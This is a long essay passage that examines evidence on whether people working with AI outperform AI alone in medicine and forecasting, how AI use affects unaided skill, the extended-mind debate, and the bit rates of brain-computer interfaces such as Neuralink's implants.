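*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the model therefore helped the physicians little, if at all, even though the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

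Later trials show larger gains, but the AI alone usually still does better than the people using it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, and that the physicians would have reached 94 per cent if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or CORA had given it.

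In 171 cases CORA was right and the physician was wrong, and physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them. In another 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31. Physicians therefore rejected CORA's answer 61 times when it was right and 31 times when it was wrong, so they failed the test that Campagner and colleagues set.

CORA's citations were meant to help physicians judge its answers, and to some extent they did. Physicians took correct advice in 77 per cent of cases when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when none seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

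CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was well behind the best models of 2026. In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they added to their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool. A plan scored well if it included what specialists considered appropriate and left out what they considered harmful, with extra weight for serious errors.

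Physicians with AI wrote better plans than physicians without it, but the best models alone still did better. The physicians who used AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers to them. GPT-5.4 might have given much better answers with better instructions, but the result shows that the physicians knew things that were missing from the answers they got.

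People and AI sometimes do better together than either does separately. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people ordered stock with help from a mathematical ordering method and a language model. They scored about 10 per cent more than the better of two simpler arrangements, a person with the method or the language model with the method. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, raters of texts about end-of-life care in intensive care units preferred those that a chatbot had drafted and physicians had revised to those written by either alone. Revising a draft may suit people better than judging an AI's verdict, because they can keep the good parts and change the rest.

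Broader reviews agree that such results are the exception in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials with language models and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* covers 52 clinical studies with similar results, and found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. The larger gain for less experienced people fits what happened to Topalov. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, doctors without specialist training made the right decision about stroke treatment 60 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with AI. The gain for expert specialists was too small to distinguish from chance.

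Some people are also better than others at working with AI, whatever their skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the results of 667 people and found that the ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were good at working out what others think and know scored higher when working with AI, but not when working alone. Even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's scores by 23 percentage points, compared with 29 for the much stronger GPT-4o. These gains are measured against people working alone, so they don't show whether a person and AI together did better than the AI would have by itself.

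Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, suggests that AI may leave physicians little room to contribute to diagnosis. The system starts from a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests to reach a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right in 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent.

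These scores compare doctors with the system and don't directly measure how doctors perform when they use it. If the physicians' mistakes on the journal cases were unrelated to the system's, only the physician would be right in about 6 per cent of cases, and only the system in about 53 per cent. To improve on the system's score, a physician using it would have to pick out the roughly one in ten of these disagreements in which she was right.

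The journal's cases are puzzles that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, and all were simulations. A doctor at the bedside can see the patient, but the system has only the information someone gives it.

### Forecasters

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters in about a year. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professionals led the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

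Whether two equally skilled partners do better together than either would alone depends on how similar their errors are. If two forecasters have errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance (the average squared error, if neither tends to forecast too high or too low) by (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The variance halves if their errors are uncorrelated and stays the same if they always make the same errors.

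A smaller gap in accuracy than one might expect can make the weaker member of a human-AI team a burden. Suppose a person's typical error is twice the AI's. Even with the best possible weighting, adding her forecast improves on the AI's alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. A simple average of the two is worse than the AI alone unless her errors tend to run in the opposite direction from the AI's. Forecasters often read the same news as the AI, so their errors are likely to be similar.

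*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a test of combining human and AI predictions of how well new businesses would do. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no better results than the model alone, and adding weaker judges generally made the results worse. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the expert had no chance to debate them with the model.

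In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues let people consult an AI while making forecasts. Among the 991 participants, those who could consult GPT-4 were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This shows that AI helps ordinary forecasters, but not that forecasters with AI are more accurate than the AI alone.

### What happens to unaided skill

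All these results come from people who still had the skills they had learned without AI, and those skills might change after years of using it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes testing people regularly with the AI switched off and recording how their scores change per month or year. If the scores fall, the team may be producing better work while its human member becomes less able. The paper's own evidence is a computer simulation, but other researchers have run such tests on people.

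Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised with their usual books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that teachers had set up to give hints without revealing the answer. All of them then sat an exam without help.

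During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI. The pupils who had learned less did not notice that they had.

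*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the AI to explain the concepts did much better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

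Both studies concern people who were learning something new. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether experts lose skills they already have. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

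The drop is what we would expect if doctors had become worse at looking for themselves, and a loss of that size would matter to patients. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The clinics also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382), so the doctors may have been more hurried. And the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. Unless the AI made them worse even while it was helping, this suggests that something else had changed too, such as the mix of patients. The study justifies running a randomised trial, but it does not prove that experts lose skills within three months.

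AI tools designed to teach can also improve what people can do without them. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson from an AI tutor and one in a well-taught class with group exercises, varying which came first. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had written worked solutions for the tutor and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. They tested the students soon after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much the students retained.

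*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. Secondary pupils worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance, and their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils outside the programme. Some of that gain must come from the extra hours of teaching, which the comparison group didn't get.

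In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves made by professional players over 71 years. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, but it rose after DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before. They studied programs whose play no human can improve on, and may partly have memorised the programs' openings. But this is still enhancement in the strict sense, because they played their own games without help.

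The students who kept or gained skill had tutors that made them do the thinking. Go players also have to think for themselves in tournaments, which ban computers. Most work is different, because employers pay for results and have little reason to slow employees down so that they learn. To an employer, an AI that writes the code in one go will usually look like a better product than one that makes the employee work through it.

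### Whether the tool is part of the mind

Some philosophers would reject these researchers' test because they see no reason why an exam without AI should reveal someone's true ability. No one thinks less of a mathematician because she needs paper, and Engelbart's experiment with the brick showed how much ordinary thinking depends on a good pencil.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known version of the argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They say that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address there and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so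 Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

If the mind can extend into the tools a person uses, some augmentation would count as enhancement. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, note that a calculator usually counts as a mere tool, but on this view a person and her calculator could form one mind that is better at arithmetic. A student who does worse without her AI would be no more deskilled than Otto, who uses a notebook as his memory, is when someone takes it away.

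Clark and Chalmers thought that only some tools qualify as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly and rarely acts without consulting it, because he can easily access its contents, and because he automatically trusts what he finds there. They suggested a fourth condition, that he had consciously accepted each entry in the past, but were unsure whether it was necessary.

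An AI assistant on a phone comes close to meeting the first two conditions for people who use it all day. It is less constant than a notebook, because the company that runs it can change it overnight, raise its price or withdraw it. Users who meet the third condition by trusting its answers without a second thought also accept its mistakes, as most of the physicians did when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. If they check its answers instead, they are treating it as Inga would treat a knowledgeable friend, whom Clark and Chalmers would not usually count as part of her mind.

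Otto avoids this dilemma because he wrote the notebook himself and had already judged what went into it. This makes the fourth condition more important for AI than it was for notebooks. An AI can meet the condition when it stores a user's own notes and reminds her of them, but not when it gives her a diagnosis she has never considered. Today's AI can therefore serve as an extended memory, but its judgements are better described as advice.

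In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always thought with their bodies and tools as well as their brains, and that worries about AI repeat old worries about writing. He takes the Go players as evidence that AI can prompt new human ideas. He also accepts that people will have to learn which of its answers to trust and when. The experiments suggest that this skill depends on knowing the subject. If so, even on Clark's view, it is still worth testing what people can do without AI, because they need that ability to correct the tool. They would no longer need it for that purpose only where the AI had become so reliable that correcting it did more harm than good.

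The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the extended mind thesis itself. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), they argue that something can be reliably connected to a process of thought without being part of it. The dispute has lasted a quarter of a century, and no experiment seems able to settle it. The thesis is used to defend AI, but it also implies that people are more vulnerable than this defence suggests. Clark and Chalmers noted that interfering with someone's surroundings could in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. If an AI is part of its user's mind, a company that alters the AI is altering the user's mind, usually without asking.

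## Connecting brains to computers

People now use AI by typing or speaking, then reading or hearing the answer. Elon Musk thinks this exchange is much too slow. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from 2024, he said that for an AI able to send trillions of bits a second, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". He said Neuralink's long-term aim is a closer partnership between people and AI through a faster connection. Implants from Neuralink and several research groups already let paralysed people talk, write and use computers, and they provide some evidence about how fast such a connection can be and what limits it.

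### From a neuron to a word

When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse, called a spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A fine electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of the cell can detect the spike. Most implants that read from the brain are in the motor cortex, the strip that controls movement. In many paralysed people the damage is further down, in the spinal cord or the nerves, so neurons in the motor cortex still fire when the person tries to move.

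*Brain-computer device helps man speak* (NIH, 2026) profiles Casey Harrell, who can no longer speak clearly because he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns his attempts at speech into text.

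1. Harrell tries to say a sentence, either aloud or by moving his mouth silently, and neurons in his speech area fire.
2. The electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons and a blurred signal from those further away. A computer sums these up in short slices of time.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the basic sounds of English.
4. A language model finds the words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, that best fit both those estimates and the usual patterns of English.
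5. The words appear on a screen. Harrell can correct them with his eyes or with a cursor, and the computer can read them aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. By his own strict ratings, 53 per cent were exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, 26 per cent were mostly right, and about 8 per cent were wrong.

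The language model makes the system accurate, but it also makes mistakes harder to spot, because even a wrong guess comes out as fairly normal English. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, but a listener could not have known which part he didn't mean. He therefore has to check the text himself, and he has more to check when the software fills in more from a weak signal.

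A cursor needs a simpler decoder. In the most basic kind, the computer multiplies each electrode's firing rate *r* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get the cursor's horizontal speed:

speed = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. During calibration, the user tries to move towards targets at known positions, and the software calculates the weights that best reproduce those movements. After that, she watches the cursor as she steers and corrects small errors, as a driver does in a car that pulls to the left.

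The weights go out of date because the recorded signals change from day to day. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week on recalibration, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). One remedy is to train the decoder first on large amounts of older recordings. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to fill in hidden parts of 367 hours of recordings. After further training on attempted speech, the network decoded sentences more accurately than earlier systems. About 269 of those hours came from monkeys doing movement tasks, so some of what such a network learns must be common to brain recordings in general, not specific to speech.

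### Writing to the brain

To send information to the brain, a computer converts measurements from a camera or touch sensor into a pattern of pulses, which electrodes deliver to nearby neurons. If the neurons respond in the right way, the person sees or feels something.

This works best where the nervous system already receives orderly signals from a sense organ. Science Corp's vision implant, PRIMA, was cleared for sale in the European Union in July 2026 (Neurotech Notables, 2026). It stimulates the retina, where neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring points in the scene. Researchers have also stimulated the brain's touch area to give a paralysed man some feeling from a robotic arm, which helped him control it better. Neuralink plans to trial a visual cortex implant in blind people. Musk expects its images to be coarse at first and eventually sharper than normal sight.

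Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, partly because electric current spreads. An electrode can record from one neuron, but when it delivers a pulse it usually activates many cells around it, including some whose fibres only pass nearby. Calibration is also harder. To read an intended movement, an engineer can ask the user to attempt one and record what happens, but nobody knows which pattern of activity would give a particular person a particular idea. The user can delete a wrong word from a screen before sending it, but she experiences a wrong pulse as soon as it arrives. Too much current can damage tissue or set off a seizure.

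Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that physical skills cannot be loaded into the brain like files, as some enthusiasts hope, because they do not exist in a form that anyone could copy. A pianist's brain has adapted through years of practice to her own hands, muscles and hearing, so her pattern of brain activity would not fit someone with different hands. A cyclist learns balance by wobbling, feeling the error and correcting it. Brain stimulation might speed up this learning, but the learner's body would still have to take part. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. This would be difficult because memories seem to depend on connections among many neurons, arranged differently in each brain.

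### What each kind of device can detect

Electrodes inside the brain give the most detailed signals but require the riskiest surgery. The table compares them with the main alternatives, using rough figures for detail.

| Device | What it senses | Detail | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Spikes from neurons near each tip | Single cells, within milliseconds | Brain surgery, bleeding, infection, electrodes that shift |
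| Electrodes on the brain's surface or its outer membrane | Combined voltage of thousands of neurons | About a millimetre, within milliseconds | Surgery through the skull, infection |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Combined voltage, through the vessel wall | Several millimetres, within milliseconds | Clots or damage to the vessel |
| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow near active neurons | About a tenth of a millimetre, after a second or more | The skull blocks much of the sound, so clear images may need surgery |
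| Nanoparticles | Voltage near each particle, converted into another signal | Possibly close to single cells | Unproven in people, with unknown long-term effects |
| Magnetic scanner outside the head | Magnetic fields from large groups of neurons | About a centimetre, within milliseconds | A bulky machine, but no surgery |

Neuralink uses the first method. Basenor's *Neuralink Trial Participant Audrey Crews Creates Art With Her Mind* describes the company's implant as the size of an American quarter, with more than 1,000 electrodes on 128 threads that a robot inserts into the motor cortex. Some threads slipped out of the brain of the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his cursor score falling from about 8 bits a second to about 2, then recovering after engineers rewrote the software to make better use of the remaining electrodes.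 In May 2026, surgeons in Toronto inserted the threads straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open. According to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*, the company expects this to make the operation faster and safer.

Other companies accept a weaker signal in exchange for less invasive surgery. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but its users are mostly limited to simple choices and clicks. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain. In March 2026, China approved Neuracle's NEO, an implant whose electrodes rest on the dura, the brain's outer membrane. NEO helps people with spinal injuries to grasp objects, which takes far fewer distinct commands than speech. Its approval is a milestone for treatment but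 provides little evidence about high-speed links to AI.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to reach healthy people as well as patients. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced a stake in the company and named three brain-interface researchers, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, among the other founders. Paradromics, a rival of Merge Labs, says the approach relies on gene therapy and ultrasound imaging, both still experimental for this purpose. Ultrasound can cover much more of the brain than a set of electrodes. But it detects changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more, so it would be a poor way to steer a cursor. Gene therapy might help by making neurons produce molecules that ultrasound can detect directly. OpenAI expects AI to interpret the user's intentions from "limited and noisy signals", so the software, like Harrell's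 language model, would be guessing part of what the user wants.

Subsense, another start-up, hopes to avoid surgery by sending nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. The particles would convert the voltage around neurons into a signal that a device outside the head could read. They would also stimulate neurons by converting a magnetic field into small currents. If this worked, it would remove healthy people's strongest reason to refuse an interface. But getting enough particles to the right cells, and getting them out again, are unsolved problems.

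Devices outside the head are already useful for research. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity. Meta trained it on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours typing in a magnetic scanner. The volunteers were typing with their fingers, so the system did not help them write any faster.

### What 11.32 bits a second means

In October 2026 Neuralink reported a new record for controlling a cursor, 11.32 bits a second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually calculate the information transfer rate for selecting targets as

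*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *I*)/*t*

where *N* is the number of targets, *C* and *I* are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula was designed for on-screen keyboards. One of the *N* keys deletes the last character, so only the other *N* − 1 carry a message. A wrong selection cancels out a right one because the user has to spend another selection deleting it.

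Neuralink's test is a game in which the user clicks on squares in a grid. The public version, *Play Webgrid*, has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 squares, so each net correct selection (right minus wrong) is worth log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. A score of 11.32 bits per second therefore takes 1.10 net selections a second, or 66 a minute, which a player could reach with 70 right and 4 wrong. On a 30-by-30 grid, which Neuralink has also used, the same score would take about 69 a minute. The game can also call for different kinds of click. If three kinds each counted as separate targets on the larger grid, 57 a minute would be enough. Under any of these settings, the user picks about one square a second.

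Most of the score therefore comes from the size of the grid. With only four squares, the same 66 selections a minute would give 1.7 bits a second. Doubling the number of squares adds one bit to each selection, provided the user can hit the smaller squares just as quickly.

People using a mouse typically score between 8 and 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink said the new record of 11.32 was better than most able-bodied people could manage (quoted in ETV Bharat, 2026). That is probably true, but ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts the best score at the company at 17.1, which is so far above the implant record that someone must have achieved it by hand. The 11.32 was also the best participant's best run. Six people set personal records with the new software, and three of them beat the previous implant record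 of 10.39.

The improvement came from better software trained on more data. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and 26 by June, and together they have recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity. The first participant supplied over 9,000 of those hours, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The company used the recordings to train networks that convert each person's shifting signals into a more stable form. For some users, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. Training models on several people's data together has not yet improved live control, so the system cannot simply apply what it learned from others to a new user.

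Neuralink also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the square the user has in mind. If this becomes reliable, an implant could be faster than a healthy hand, which has to move a mouse across the distance in between.

### Speech, and a test on sheep

Neuralink has a separate trial for people who have lost their speech. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reviewed two speech implants from 2023. Card and colleagues tested Harrell by asking him to repeat sentences from a screen.

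| System | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Stanford University, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, trying to speak aloud, 2026 | 31 | under 1% | 125,000 |
| Harrell, mouthing silently, 2026 | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, one participant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

Neuralink's is the fastest large-vocabulary result in the table, with far fewer errors than the 2023 systems. It is still only about half the speed of ordinary conversation, which is 160 words a minute according to the review. People type on smartphones at about 36 words a minute, so these implants already compete with phone typing for short messages.

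Slower systems can suit some people better. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. One user reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, after calibrating on as few as 30 sentences.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a data rate of more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, which it says is over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first results. The company put its implant in the auditory cortex of sheep, played them sequences of tones, and used software to work out from the brain activity which tones they had heard. The bit rate is the mutual information between the real tones and the software's guesses, meaning how much a guess reduces uncertainty about the tone. In a demonstration, engineers spelled out text with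 five tones for each letter and recovered it from a sheep's brain activity at the speed of a skilled reader.

This is a sensible way to test the hardware, and Paradromics says that such tests do not replace trials with users. But the engineers chose how fast to play the tones to the sheep, whereas a person selecting squares or words has to make each choice before a device can detect it. The result shows that the implant can carry 200 bits a second if something supplies them. The dispute over Musk's plans is mainly about whether a person could.

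### Would a faster link speed up thought?

Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink would reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. In October 2026 he predicted that output from its implants would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. Progress so far has been much slower. The company's best cursor score rose from 8.0 bits a second in May 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026, and at that rate of growth it would take nearly 80 years to reach a million. Musk expects implants with many more electrodes to speed this up, and they may if the number of electrodes limits the score.

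Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, gave reasons to doubt that in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They collected measurements of how fast people do many kinds of task and found that nearly all were around 10 bits a second. Their measure counts only differences that change the result, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. Each letter of English text carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. A fast typist at 120 words a minute, with five letters to a word, therefore produces ten letters, or about 10 bits, a second.

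The same method gives about 13 bits a second for ordinary conversation and about 6 for Neuralink's 75 words a minute. (Paradromics puts speech at about 40, because estimates depend on how much they account for the predictability of speech.) A million bits a second would be 200,000 words a second, or roughly two novels. No one has that much to say, so most of those bits would have to be something other than language.

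An implant could bypass fingers and tongues, but they don't seem to be the only cause of the slow rate. Zheng and Meister's figures include tasks where muscles hardly matter. In blindfolded contests, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. The best players memorise one in about five and a half seconds, or about 12 bits a second, and during that time they only have to look and remember.

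Jiang explains why better implants need not change this much. He distinguishes what a device records, what software can decode from the recording, and what a person means to express. Harrell's implant shows how much these can differ. Standard equipment samples each electrode 30,000 times a second at 16 bits a sample, so 256 electrodes produce about 120 million bits a second. By the measure above, the decoded sentences carry about 5 bits a second. The implant already records at more than a hundred times Musk's megabit a second, but Harrell still communicates no faster than a slow talker.

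Software could decode more than the words a user chooses. A sensitive enough implant might pick up a word he considered and rejected, or an irritation he would rather keep to himself. Jiang regards these as information about the user rather than communication from him, because communication requires him to select and approve what goes out. Jiang thinks that as implants improve, selection and approval will increasingly limit how fast the user can communicate.

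Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* defends high data rates. The company counts 14 major groups of joints, allows each group 10 possible positions, and samples them 10 times a second. That gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second, nearly 50 times Zheng and Meister's figure. But this calculation assumes that every group moves to a random position every tenth of a second. In real movement, each position follows closely from the last and the joints work together, so anyone who knows that a person is walking can predict most of what her knees will do. The true figure must be much lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits a second for a dancer or a gymnast.

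Paradromics's better argument is about experience. Zheng and Meister suggest that a blind person could get a spoken description of a scene instead of an implant that restores images. The company replies that reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it, and that people who have lost the use of their limbs want to move for themselves rather than give orders to a robot. This is a good reason to build implants with high data rates for patients, but it does not support Musk's prediction, which is about how fast people can tell things to a computer.

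Jiang acknowledges that all these measurements come from people using natural bodies, so the brain might produce plans or ideas faster than any task has yet revealed. Harrell's experience suggests that the body does slow communication. When he stopped trying to make sounds and only mouthed the words, his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. But he was recovering part of an ability that disease had taken from him, and a healthy person already speaks at three times that speed.

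Jiang finds a hint that the brain's speed is deeply built in. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet the main brain rhythms have similar frequencies in small and large species. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the brain has had to match the speed of muscles, which work in much the same way in all mammals. If he is right, thought evolved to be about as fast as the body could act on it. This is still speculation, and it concerns movement more than abstract thought.

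Musk notes that people can listen to recordings at one and a half times or twice normal speed, so they can take in speech faster than others produce it. This suggests some room to speed up receiving, perhaps by a factor of two. He also calculates that a person communicates less than one bit a second on average over a whole day, which he takes as a sign of how slow people are. But people can speak at 13 bits a second, so the low average equally shows that they don't use their existing channel for most of the day, mostly because they are asleep or have nothing to say or no one to say it to.

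He also concedes that squeezing thoughts into a few words may help people find what matters in them. He expects a faster link to make communication "far more verbose", just as phone apps grew to fill the available memory. The number of bits sent would then grow more than the amount people tell each other.

A language model can turn three words from a user into a page of text without any implant. An implant that predicted her intentions could make even the three words unnecessary, but she would still have to read the page to know whether she agreed with it, and people read only about 240 words a minute. If she approved the page without reading it, the speed would come from the AI.

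A direct link could save the second or two that people spend moving a mouse or finding a key, and it could free their hands. That might help a pilot or a surgeon a great deal. But it wouldn't reduce the time people need to think, which in most work with AI is longer than the time they spend typing.

### Restoration and enhancement

Nearly all of these implants' achievements have been in restoring lost abilities. Harrell could speak before his illness, and at 56 words a minute he has recovered about a third of normal conversational speed. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists trials for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment and severe loss of vision. The speech trial's target is 140 words a minute, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*, which is a little below ordinary conversation and modest beside Musk's predictions.

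The cursor record is the best candidate for an enhancement, since a paralysed person did better at the game than most people do with a mouse. But it is a narrow one, and Neuralink's participants practise far more than a typical computer user. A fair test would compare them with able-bodied players who had practised as much. Still, if scores keep rising past the best anyone can do by hand, the first people with a superhuman ability from an implant will be people who cannot move their hands. Musk wants to give patients more than normal abilities before offering implants to anyone else.

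Experiments on memory come closer to enhancing thought. They rely on people with epilepsy whose doctors have already placed electrodes deep in their brains to find the source of their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, while eight patients remembered pictures. They built a model of the firing patterns that went with correct answers and then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients' short-term recall improved by 37 per cent, and their recall after a longer delay by 35 per cent.

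In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues instead taught a computer to recognise when a patient's brain was in a poor state for learning, and stimulated it only at those moments. Across 25 patients, this raised the chance of recalling a word by 15 per cent. Two years earlier, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had reported that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region without such careful timing made memory worse in 49 patients.

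These results show that well-timed pulses can help a brain store information, which most work on writing to the brain has not achieved. They do not show that anyone's memory rose above normal. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so a patient who improves by a third may only have caught up with other people. Pulses that compensate for lapses in attention would also help less in someone whose attention seldom lapses. And remembering a list of words for an hour is very different from understanding more.

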